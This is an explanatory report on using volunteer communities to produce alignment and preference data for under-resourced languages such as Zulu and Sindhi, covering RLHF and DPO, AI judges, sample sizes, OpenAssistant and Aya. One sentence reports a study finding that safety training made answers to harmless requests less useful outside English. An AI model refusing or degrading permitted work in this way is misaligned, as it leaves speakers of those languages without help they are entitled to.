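# Volunteer Communities as a Source of Alignment Data for Under-Resourced Languages

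## Alignment data, under-resourced languages and the idea of a commons

Alignment data is human-made material that developers use to train an AI model to behave as people want. Most of it consists of example requests paired with good answers, or records of which of two answers a person judged better. English has plenty of both, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have almost none. One proposed remedy is for speakers of these languages to make the data themselves, unpaid, much as volunteers write Wikipedia. It is an open question whether they can make data good enough to train on and keep making it for years, which is necessary because models and the ways people use them keep changing.

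Zulu is the first language of well over ten million people, most of them in South Africa, and Sindhi of more than thirty million, most of them in Pakistan. The answers a Zulu speaker gets from AI depend heavily on the model. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same safe and harmful requests in English and in ten African languages, including Zulu. An AI judge scored the answers out of 100 for safety and language quality. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the ten, scored almost as well on safety in the African languages as in English (96.7 against 98.8), but noticeably worse on language (86.2 against 99.0). Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model that anyone can download, fell from 76.0 in English to 32.2 in the African languages on safety, and from 74.1 to 8.4 on language. *AfriGuard* often found "incidental non-assistance", where an answer to a harmful request gives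 no help only because it is too garbled to be useful. The scores are averages over ten languages, so results for Zulu itself may be better or worse, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same family as the top scorer. Neither point explains much of a drop as large as Llama's.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) also found gaps, with answers in Swahili, Hindi and Hebrew consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A translation check suggests that the gap for Hindi isn't just the AI judge scoring the language lower, since English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, which fits GPT-5.6 Luna's scores better than Llama's.

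For Sindhi, the first difficulty is finding any data to train or test on. *Pragyaan* (2025) includes 100,000 preference items in ten Indian languages, but Sindhi is not among them. In *SiNFluD*, Ali, Noor and Tumrani (2026) built a test set of Sindhi figurative language, and two native speakers did all the labelling.

### From raw model to assistant

A raw language model, which has had only its initial training on web text, continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that begins a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been further trained to act as an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops.

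That further training grew out of a method that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. The first stage uses instruction data, which consists of requests followed by good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, but now only on these examples, until it tends to answer requests. The second stage uses preference data. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. In the final stage, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving far from where it began, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people compared.

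Lambert also describes a newer stage in which models train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. There is no answer key for the tone of a condolence letter in Zulu, so that kind of behaviour still depends on somebody's opinion.

To get from picks to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out in the form that language-model training uses. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

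P(a person prefers A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five to both doesn't change it. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 about 1.22, and 3.32 divided by their sum is about 0.73. These scores amount to a prediction that about 73 people in 100 would choose A.

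A Zulu speaker reads both answers. If she picks A, the error that training is meant to reduce is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, and the two scores move slightly further apart. If she picks B, perhaps because A is grammatical but reads like a bad translation, the error is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the scores shift towards B about 2.7 times as strongly. So a judgment the reward model rated unlikely changes it more than one it rated likely. The adjustment is equally strong whether she picked B because she knows something about Zulu that the model has not captured or because she misread the question, so it can help or harm the model.

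Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, compares an answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the starting model. The answer's score is the logarithm of that ratio, times a constant β. The full expression has another term, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the scores differ by 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, and the formula gives A a 53% chance of being chosen. Training on people's choices raises that chance wherever they chose A.

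The choice of method hardly matters to volunteers, because both methods use the same data: a request, two answers and a record of which answer the volunteer preferred. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert ones, which is encouraging for anyone recruiting the public. Lambert puts the data budgets that open projects could not afford at somewhere between $100,000 and $1 million.

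The cheap alternative is AI feedback, in which a model judges instead of a person. It is doubtful whether the savings are worth it for a language that models write badly, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that AI judges still need human oversight, especially where the harm is subtle.

How much alignment data can help in a language depends partly on how much ordinary text the language has. In Lambert's account, preference training needs a strong starting point, and light further training mostly draws out abilities that the raw model already has. If the raw model was trained on hardly any Sindhi, a thousand careful judgments about its Sindhi will not supply the missing vocabulary.

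### Which languages are under-resourced

An under-resourced language is one with little digital text, few datasets and few trained specialists, however many people speak it. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, classifies over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource, so the label does little to distinguish one language from another.

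According to *In Data or Invisible* (2026), only one of the studies it reviewed classifies languages quantitatively. That study, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorted about 2,500 languages by their number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for raw text, and their number of entries in two large dataset catalogues, a proxy for labelled text.

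| Class | Nickname | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

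Zulu is in class 2, meaning it has a small set of labelled data and some people working on it. The classes are six years old and do not count alignment data separately, and a language can have a thriving Wikipedia but no preference data. Even with these weaknesses, the classes help show where volunteers could start. Class 0 languages have virtually no text to train on, so a model is unlikely to produce two answers worth comparing, and volunteers would have to collect text first.

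The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many datasets exist for it. Joshi and colleagues compared two national languages, which their conference slides identify as Dutch and Somali. Dutch has 29 million speakers and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali has 18 million speakers and two datasets.

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, found the same mismatch in the models shared on the website Hugging Face. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for about 30% of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale), and a language with ten times the speakers has only about twice the models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million, while Chittagonian, with 13 million, has one. These figures measure effort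 rather than quality because, as Occhini and colleagues point out, a model's presence on the site does not mean that it works. State backing seems to matter a lot, since the 116 or so best-supplied languages are, with few exceptions, official languages of states or international bodies.

Raw text in African languages is scarce online. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by Data Science for Social Impact, a lab at the University of Pretoria, reports on the languages in Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that developers often start from when they need text. In its October 2026 count, 0.057% of the pages were in an African language, or fewer than six in ten thousand.

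The count depends on the accuracy of the pages' language labels. Common Crawl uses software that can identify 160 languages, and by the lab's count the archive recognizes just 28 African ones. A Hausa page that the software labels as Arabic is missed. The software probably also mislabels pages in other languages as African ones. When the lab took a shortlist of 892,000 pages and required two better detectors to agree on the language, only 109,062 passed. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower than 0.057%, but it would still be very small unless the error were enormous.

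The lab then recruited 85 contributors in 19 countries, who collected 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for the crawler. The crawl in late 2025 added 343,000 African-language pages, and the number of pages in Setswana rose by 279%. Data Science for Social Impact credits the campaign, though it compared the results only with the previous crawl. Even if the campaign accounts for only part of the increase, that is a lot of text for 85 people's work. The lab's text is unevenly spread across languages, however. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the 18.6 billion tokens (word fragments) it has gathered from all its sources, while 173 of the 256 languages have under a million tokens each.

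### Staff, crowd workers and volunteers

Judging answers takes more work than finding web addresses, and so far paid workers have done much of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces where the best-known preference datasets came from. Anthropic hired and trained a small group of contractors for one, and Peking University used 28 of its own annotators for another. An employer can train such workers, set their hours and dismiss them.

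Paid crowd workers take individual tasks through online platforms such as Prolific. They can be recruited quickly, but only where a platform operates, and Ziems and colleagues note that coverage is patchy across the world. Volunteers are not paid per task, though a project may offer them prizes or recognition. They choose what to work on, so they do not necessarily contribute in the languages where data is scarce. OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION, collected conversations and ratings in 35 languages from more than 13,000 volunteers, but half of the material was in English.

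Real projects often blur these distinctions. *AfriGuard* resembles a community effort in that many of its researchers belong to Masakhane, a grassroots network for African language technology. But Azime and colleagues paid their annotators more than the average daily wage, with support from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. Grok 3, a commercial model, wrote the requests and answers in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers reviewed the results. That may be a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it doesn't produce native data, which fluent speakers write or judge for themselves in their own language.

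### What kind of commons

Economists classify shared goods by whether people can be excluded from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Street lighting is a public good because nobody can easily exclude passers-by, and one person's use leaves no less light for others. Excluding people from a fishery is just as hard, but every fish caught leaves fewer for others, which makes it a common-pool resource. An openly licensed dataset is like street lighting, since downloading it leaves no less for anyone else. However, it is vulnerable to free riding, where everyone downloads the data but hardly anyone contributes.

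The volunteers' time is more like the fishery. An evening that a Zulu speaker spends comparing answers for one project is unavailable to any other, and several projects recruiting from the same few hundred willing people can wear them out. The comparison is loose, because volunteers can refuse, and they may bring friends to a project that treats them well. Collecting data also creates more work for volunteers. Common Crawl asked for web addresses and received 266 contributions from 67 people, then had to ask for native speakers to check them.

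The legal scholar Yochai Benkler calls this way of working peer production. People choose their own tasks and build something shared without direction from managers or market prices. Wikipedia is the usual example. A commons also needs a community that sets and enforces rules for using and maintaining the resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such communities among fishers and farmers. A dataset that its makers posted online in 2023 and have not touched since is a public good, but it is not a commons because no community governs or maintains it.

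A volunteer supply of alignment data must meet four conditions to count as sustainable. First, it must include enough judgments in the language to make a difference to a model. Second, somebody competent must have checked the judgments and be able to say how often they are wrong. Third, the community must keep recruiting volunteers and collecting new judgments, because volunteers leave and judgments about an old model's answers become less and less useful to developers working on a new one. Fourth, the work must not depend on any one sponsor, so that it survives when a company, foundation or government loses interest or starts to make demands.

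A project can do well on some of these and badly on others. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, October 2026) describes Togo's appeal to its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to help develop AI models for the country's languages. A government can reach far more people than a university lab, which helps it collect more data, but it can also decide which languages to ask for and when to stop asking.

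## How much native preference data a language needs

How many native preference judgments a language needs depends on what they are for and how well more easily obtained data can replace them. Developers can train a model on English preference data and rely on the behaviour to carry over, machine-translate that data, or have another model judge the answers. If these substitutes work well enough, volunteers don't need to compare answers in Zulu or Sindhi.

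Transfer is possible because a multilingual model processes its languages with partly shared internal mechanisms, so training that changes how it answers in English also changes how it answers in Basque. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, reported strong transfer in preference training across 23 languages, and much of the later work has looked for the point where transfer stops working. Transfer can also come from languages other than English. *Relic* (2025) describes helping reward models judge answers in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia by showing them a few judged examples from larger Indian languages such as Hindi and Bengali.

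When English preference data is translated into Zulu, the label showing which answer was preferred stays the same. This works when the better answer won because it was correct or complete, but fails when the difference lay in the wording. The software may turn a warm answer and a curt one into equally stiff Zulu, so the label records a preference for a difference in tone that has disappeared. English answers also contain no mistakes in Zulu grammar, so a model cannot learn from them which mistakes Zulu speakers mind. An AI judge can at least evaluate answers that a model wrote in Zulu, but the quality of its judgments depends on how well it handles the language.

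### The case for doing without volunteers

The best evidence against volunteers comes from Basque. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) set out to build an assistant for a language that has plain text but no human-written instruction data. They had 4.3 million Basque documents (about 3.5 billion tokens) and three starting models: the base Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after further training on Basque text, and the finished Llama assistant, trained mainly on English. The assistant generated four million English instructions with answers, of which one million were used in training, and the Basque-trained model produced the Basque translations. Sainz and colleagues built 18 variants from different combinations of these models and data, then compared them on benchmarks and in a public vote by Basque speakers.

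Training on Basque text made the most difference. In models that had no other Basque to learn from, it raised benchmark accuracy by up to 12 points and vote scores by over 300. Starting from an instruction-tuned model worked better than starting from a base model. For variants that combined Basque text with an instruction-tuned starting point, the language of the instructions had little effect. Voters scored them at 1038 with English instructions, 1050 with Basque instructions and 1050 with both, and these differences were within the margin of error.

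Sainz and colleagues then trained the much larger 70B assistant on only Basque text and English instructions. Voters scored the quality of its Basque at 1083, about the same as two leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1082) and GPT-4o (1093), though GPT-4o scored higher on content. Nobody wrote Basque instructions for the 70B assistant or judged its answers during training. However, the researchers did not test preference training in Basque, so their results don't show how much Basque judgments would have added.

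AI feedback has had a similar success in Norwegian. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, took a model that had already learned from a great deal of Norwegian text and gave it 1,000 English examples so that it would answer requests. For each Norwegian prompt the model then wrote eight answers, and a judge, Mistral Nemo, graded them with a good English answer beside it for reference. The training signal for each answer was

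(its grade − the average grade of the eight) / the standard deviation of the eight grades

so answers above the average became more likely and answers below it less likely. In this stage the model trained only on its own sentences, which gave it no chance to pick up the judge's clumsy Norwegian.

Five native speakers compared the results for fluency. With ties counted as half, they preferred this model to one trained on machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons, and to the judge in 91.8%. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency scale from 0 to 100, the judges scored between 39.0 and 84.2, while the models trained on their grades scored between 92.1 and 94.2. There was almost no correlation (0.067) between a judge's fluency and that of the model it graded.

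Together, these results suggest that a language needs text more than it needs human judges. A developer could collect the text, start from a model that already behaves well in English, and have a strong model grade its answers. These model judges will also improve with each new generation, even without volunteers.

### What the recipe depends on

Basque has far more text than most under-resourced languages. Its 3.5 billion tokens are nearly a fifth of what Data Science for Social Impact has gathered for all its African languages combined.

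Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, tried preference training with and without earlier training on Basque text and translated instructions. They translated UltraFeedback, an English dataset whose answers were rated by GPT-4 rather than people, into 61,135 Basque comparisons. They then trained two models on these comparisons with direct preference optimization, and a native speaker marked each model's answers to 100 requests. The model with the earlier Basque training improved from 23% to 30% correct. The other was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B assistant, which got 91% right in English, and its share of correct answers in Basque fell from 6% to 2%.

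With only 100 requests, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so chance could explain both the rise and the smaller fall. Still, these figures show little sign that 61,000 translated comparisons can compensate for a model's very limited ability in the language.

Translated answers also affect a model's style. When Samuel and colleagues translated their 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before using them, the final fluency score dropped from 94.2 to 91.0. A developer with no better data might accept that loss.

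The Norwegian method also requires a judge that understands the language, even if it writes it badly. All eight judges understood Norwegian, and the weakest answered 86.4% of the questions in a Norwegian reading test correctly. A judge may not understand Santali as well, so its comprehension would need to be tested first.

### AI judges, language by language

Researchers often skip that test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges outside English. Eight of the papers never compared the judge's output with human judgments or reference answers, and three of these used the judge on low-resource languages. Some others checked the judge only in English, where it was least likely to fail. The only sub-Saharan languages in the 33 papers were Swahili, Yoruba and Maasai.

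Indonesian, with over 200 million speakers, now has a test based on native speakers' preferences. For *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), native speakers prepared 522 prompts, and five models answered each one. Two separate groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency. They agreed closely, with scores of 0.965 and 0.862 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ratings yielded 4,099 pairs of answers with a known human preference, and *INDOPREF* tested how well twelve AI judges and reward models picked the preferred answer.

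Guessing would get half of them right, and the twelve models averaged between 63% and 74%. They did well on creative writing and open questions, at roughly 75% to 85%, and worst on translation, at 41% to 61%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 70% to 63% when its instructions were in Indonesian instead of English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed. These are 2025 models, and the best judges of late 2026 would probably do better.

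A judge may also rank answers correctly but score them more generously in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges and four reward models the same material in 23 languages. Accuracy at picking the better answer in a pair was often above 90%, but identical answers tended to score higher in languages with less text online, and the AI judges' average scores differed by up to half a point on a five-point scale.

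If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer in a language, this should do little harm to preference training within that language, because the bonus cancels out when the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers. It matters a great deal for a safety filter that applies the same cut-off to every language. One reward model ordered 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet a shared cut-off let through 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The bias could be worse in smaller languages, since *Lost in Translation* (2026) classes none of its 23 languages as low-resource.

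In African languages, how well AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. Two studies gave the judges something definite to check. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), they decided only whether a model had gone along with a request or refused it. They typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but less often and less consistently in Igbo. In *WAXAL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well a model's output kept the meaning of a reference text. On 99 items, its scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.74 in Akan and 0.68 in Amharic.

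*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) set the harder task of marking and classifying passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. The judge's results were mostly consistent over three runs, with an average overlap of 0.78 out of 1. Its score for exact matches with the passages people had marked was only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa. Agreement between human annotators was also much lower than the judge's agreement across runs, so the task accounts for some of the mismatch. But a developer could not have learned from the judge's consistency whether it was right. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking both the judge and the prompting method separately in every language, which requires speakers of each one.

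### What a modest native set adds

The clearest evidence of what native judgments add comes from Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, which all have plenty of data. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,490 questions about culture, including social norms, proverbs and everyday facts that locals take for granted. Native speakers rated 31,700 answers, most of them from nine language models, on a scale from 1 to 10. For training, Guo and colleagues paired the best and worst answers to each question, using 1,513 questions for Chinese, 644 for Arabic and 757 for Japanese. For comparison, they also trained models on translated UltraFeedback, with about 1,700 comparisons in Chinese and 2,000 in Arabic. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to new questions, and its scores correlated with native speakers' at 0.93.

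| Model | Language | Before | Translated UltraFeedback | Native CARE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Chinese | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
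| Mistral 7B | Arabic | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

The native data produced better results in seven of the eight comparisons and nearly the same result in the other, even though the Arabic set had only a third as many preference pairs. The difference in size was greater in Japanese, where Llama's original score of 2.63 rose to 3.11 with 757 native pairs and fell to 2.55 with 12,900 translated pairs from another dataset, OpenOrca. CARE had an advantage because its test questions came from the same collection as its training questions, and the generic data was not about culture. But the CARE-trained models also improved in most cases on two outside tests of cultural knowledge.

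Mistral, which started with the least knowledge, gained little in Chinese and almost nothing in Japanese. A version of Llama with extra training on Japanese text and instructions scored 5.69 before training on CARE data and 6.01 afterwards. The CARE preferences added about a third of a point, compared with about three points from the extra Japanese training.

In a separate test on Chinese, a quarter of the comparisons, fewer than 400, was enough for a visible improvement, and scores went on rising as Guo and colleagues added more. If a few hundred judgments help, it is natural to try to stretch them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They took 500 pairs for which people had chosen the better answer, and recorded the activations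 for each answer in the middle layers of the model. From these they fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, which estimates the chance that an answer is of the preferred kind as

σ(W · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights and offset the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The probe then labelled 50,000 pairs that nobody had judged, by choosing the answer with the higher estimate, and the model trained on those.

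Stretching beat direct training on the same 500 judgments in four models out of five. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 real judgments, roughly two to five times as many, to match it. Most of the data was in English and an AI judge picked most of the winners, so stretching may be less effective in Zulu. It also requires a model that can write 50,000 pairs of Zulu answers worth labelling.

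### Hundreds of votes or thousands of comparisons

Ranking models takes far fewer judgments than training them. Suppose Zulu speakers vote between models A and B, and a share p of them prefers A. With n independent votes, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The error is largest when p is one half, so that is the safe value to plan with. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

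1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.05

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

which rounds up to 385 votes. If 60% of them go to A, the true share probably lies between 55% and 65%. A margin of 2.5 points takes four times as many votes, or 1,537.

Ten models make 45 pairs, or 17,325 votes at 385 per pair. A ranking needs fewer because the Bradley–Terry model pools the results, so a vote between A and C also helps to place A against B. The Basque vote had only about 60 votes per pair if all 21 models took part, but it still placed the main contenders to within 10 to 20 points. On the same scale, the original 8B assistant and GPT-4o were 466 points apart.

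The figure of 385 also holds only if the votes are independent. Votes from a small group of volunteers will not be, because votes by the same person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between one person's votes. If ten people cast all 385 votes and r is 0.05, the votes are equivalent to only about 134 independent ones, and the margin grows to 8.5 points. Forty voters are much better than ten, even if the total number of votes stays the same.

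Training a reward model takes more data than comparing two models. Votes between two models estimate a single number, while a reward model has to learn from the text of the answers what people like, in recipes, condolence letters and questions about tax. Each comparison shows only which of two answers won. Hundreds of comparisons per language were enough for CARE, but it covered one subject and didn't use a separate reward model. Galatolo and Beloucif's results suggest that direct training needs at least 1,000 to 2,500 comparisons to beat stretching, and their full training sets had 50,000. A few thousand comparisons is a sensible target for a general-purpose set in one language, but this is a working estimate because none of these experiments trained a reward model on increasing amounts of native data in an under-resourced language.

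The Norwegian raters each needed 15 to 20 hours for 300 pairs of long answers, or three to four minutes a pair. At that pace, 385 votes would take 19 to 26 hours and 5,000 comparisons would take 250 to 333 hours, not counting the time to check them.

### What carries over and what needs speakers

The ability to refuse dangerous requests carries over fairly well from English. Sainz and colleagues found that an 8B model built from the raw Llama gave unsafe answers to 44% of dangerous prompts in Basque, compared with 24% for one built from the English-trained assistant. For the 70B model with Basque text, the rate was 4% in both Basque and English. These figures are rough, since every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the test used only 25 prompts. The original 8B assistant gave unsafe answers to only 8% of the Basque prompts. That low rate is misleading because the model understood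 too little Basque to be harmful, much like the incidental non-assistance in *AfriGuard*.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that safety training generally made answers to harmless requests less useful in other languages than in English, often while also protecting users less.

Models learn fluency mostly from text, as the Norwegian results show, and AI judges are comparatively good at recognizing it. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 and native speakers scored language lessons in ten African languages, and their scores were closest on coherence and naturalness. The model gave lower scores than the speakers on teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, with some of the wider gaps in Yoruba and Zulu. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found the opposite error in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model agreed well with a human annotator on one of four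 criteria (0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but on two others agreement was only about 0.1, and its average score was roughly ten times the human's. No standard correction would fix both judges, and a developer without native speakers would not know whether to raise or lower the scores.

Learning preferences that differ from the usual ones also seems to require speakers. Galatolo and Beloucif studied the preferences of people from varied backgrounds and found that a raw model's activations separated the answers these people liked from those they rejected, but that much of this separation was lost after standard alignment training. An aligned model may therefore be a poor judge for people whose preferences were not in its training data.

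Connotation is even harder to get from English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's English and Swahili answers about age. The English answer ended with "they're still learning", and the Swahili answer with "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness"). The AI judge classed them as similar, but the native annotator did not, because *utoto* is harsher. The judge and the annotator agreed on 95% of items overall, but identifying the other 5% required a Swahili speaker.

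## What volunteers have produced so far

Between 2023 and early 2026, five projects gathered more than a million ratings, votes, labels and pieces of writing from the public, which makes a few thousand comparisons in one language a small target. Very few of these contributions are choices between two model answers in an under-resourced language. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers that other people had written, Aya's wrote instruction data, and FineWeb-C's graded web pages. Only two projects ran an arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous model answers and vote for one, and these two worked mainly in Basque and French.

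### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant started in January 2023 as an attempt to make an open alternative to ChatGPT. Volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. One person wrote a request, others wrote the replies they thought a good assistant would give, and somebody else wrote the user's next message. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) call the result a conversation tree in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The first request is the root, each reply is a branch, and any path from the root reads as a complete conversation.

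The website split this work into single tasks, so even a person who wrote only one reply contributed something usable. Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. Several of them first checked each opening request for spam, because dozens of later tasks might depend on it. The software dropped any request that failed this check; otherwise, the request's tree of messages grew until it reached its target size. While a tree was growing, volunteers rated its messages for qualities such as politeness and creativity, and ranked competing replies from best to worst. Under the guidelines, volunteers were to set aside their own beliefs, put accuracy and helpfulness first, and rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one.

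Volunteers often ranked the same replies differently, so the project merged their rankings using ranked pairs, a method from voting theory. Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Then B beats C by 7 votes to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts B over C and A over B, then skips C over A. The merged order is A, B, C, so a reward model trained on it learns to score A above C, although five of the nine volunteers preferred C.

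Volunteers earned points instead of money, and the points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing a reply earned more points than writing a request. Many of the points for a reply came later, and only if other people ranked it highly. A reply could also lose points if others marked it as spam. A separate leaderboard, the Trollboard, listed the users with the most complaints and down-votes so that a few moderators could find the worst offenders among thousands of users.

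Some users pasted in answers from ChatGPT. Kilcher and colleagues banned those they caught, deleted their messages and searched the remaining messages for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". They acknowledge that these measures could not remove all the ChatGPT text.

Over 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings to OpenAssistant Conversations, but most of its conversation trees are incomplete. So many people wanted to write opening requests that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 trees consist of one request with no reply. Only 10,968 trees were completed, and they contain 92,365 messages.

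The data covers 35 languages, but five of them (English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian) account for over 83% of the messages. The other 30 average fewer than 1,000 messages each. English leads because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers. Spanish comes second, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to publicity from well-known people in Spanish-language machine learning. This is encouraging for smaller languages because publicity costs much less than paying annotators.

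In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, and the project found them through its own chat server, so the exact share of men is uncertain. Still, the figure would have to be far off for the contributors to resemble the general public. A small number of heavy users also produced a large part of the data.

Training on the rankings had mixed results. Kilcher and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on the conversations, then trained it further with a reward model built from the rankings. The extra training raised its score in a ranking of chat models from 979 to 1068 and barely changed its average on general language tests (68.0 before, 68.5 after), but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. OpenAI's InstructGPT had improved much more consistently with the same kind of training.

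Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the difference lies partly in what people ranked. OpenAI's annotators compared answers written by a model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers compared answers written by people. Rankings of human-written answers would leave the reward model less accurate on the model-written answers it has to score in training. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they planned to test it by collecting rankings of their own models' answers. If they are right, a Zulu project should ask its volunteers to judge model answers, even clumsy ones, rather than each other's.

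OpenAssistant lasted about ten months. Kilcher announced its end in a video on 24 October 2023, which Willison summarizes in *OpenAssistant is Completed*. The organizers considered the project a success because other teams had used the dataset in training, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams. They did not cite a lack of people willing to write and rank. A notice from LAION, the non-profit behind the project, confirms that it has concluded.

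### Aya

Aya's purpose was to collect data in languages other than English, which were a bonus for OpenAssistant. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, ran the year-long project, which included eight months of data collection. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 requests with answers in 65 languages, 31 of which are low-resource under Joshi and colleagues' classification. English makes up about 2% of the data, whereas Singh and colleagues put its share of OpenAssistant's data at 42.8%.

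Volunteers could write a request and a good answer from scratch, edit somebody else's pair, or rate an edited pair. To give people something to edit from the first day, the team loaded the site with about a million machine-translated examples. Only 7,757 edited translations ended up in the dataset, compared with 138,844 pairs that volunteers wrote themselves and 43,641 edits of those. The number of edited translations is probably low because most people would rather write about their own culture than correct machine translations. Volunteers may instead have looked at many translations and found little to fix, since an edit counted only if it changed at least five characters.

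Volunteers often wrote material that had no English source. The Telugu group contributed as many poems as it could find in a traditional form called Sathakam, which chatbots handled badly. Some contributors worked on the data with their grandparents.

The amount of data varies widely across the 65 languages. Malagasy has 14,597 items and Kurdish has 79, and a language needed only 50 contributions to be included. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote and edited everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had only one person.

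A model trained on Aya's Zulu data learns one person's Zulu, including that person's spelling, interests and mistakes. The three-task system could do little about this because it relied on a second speaker to edit what the first had written. Sindhi had only one active annotator.

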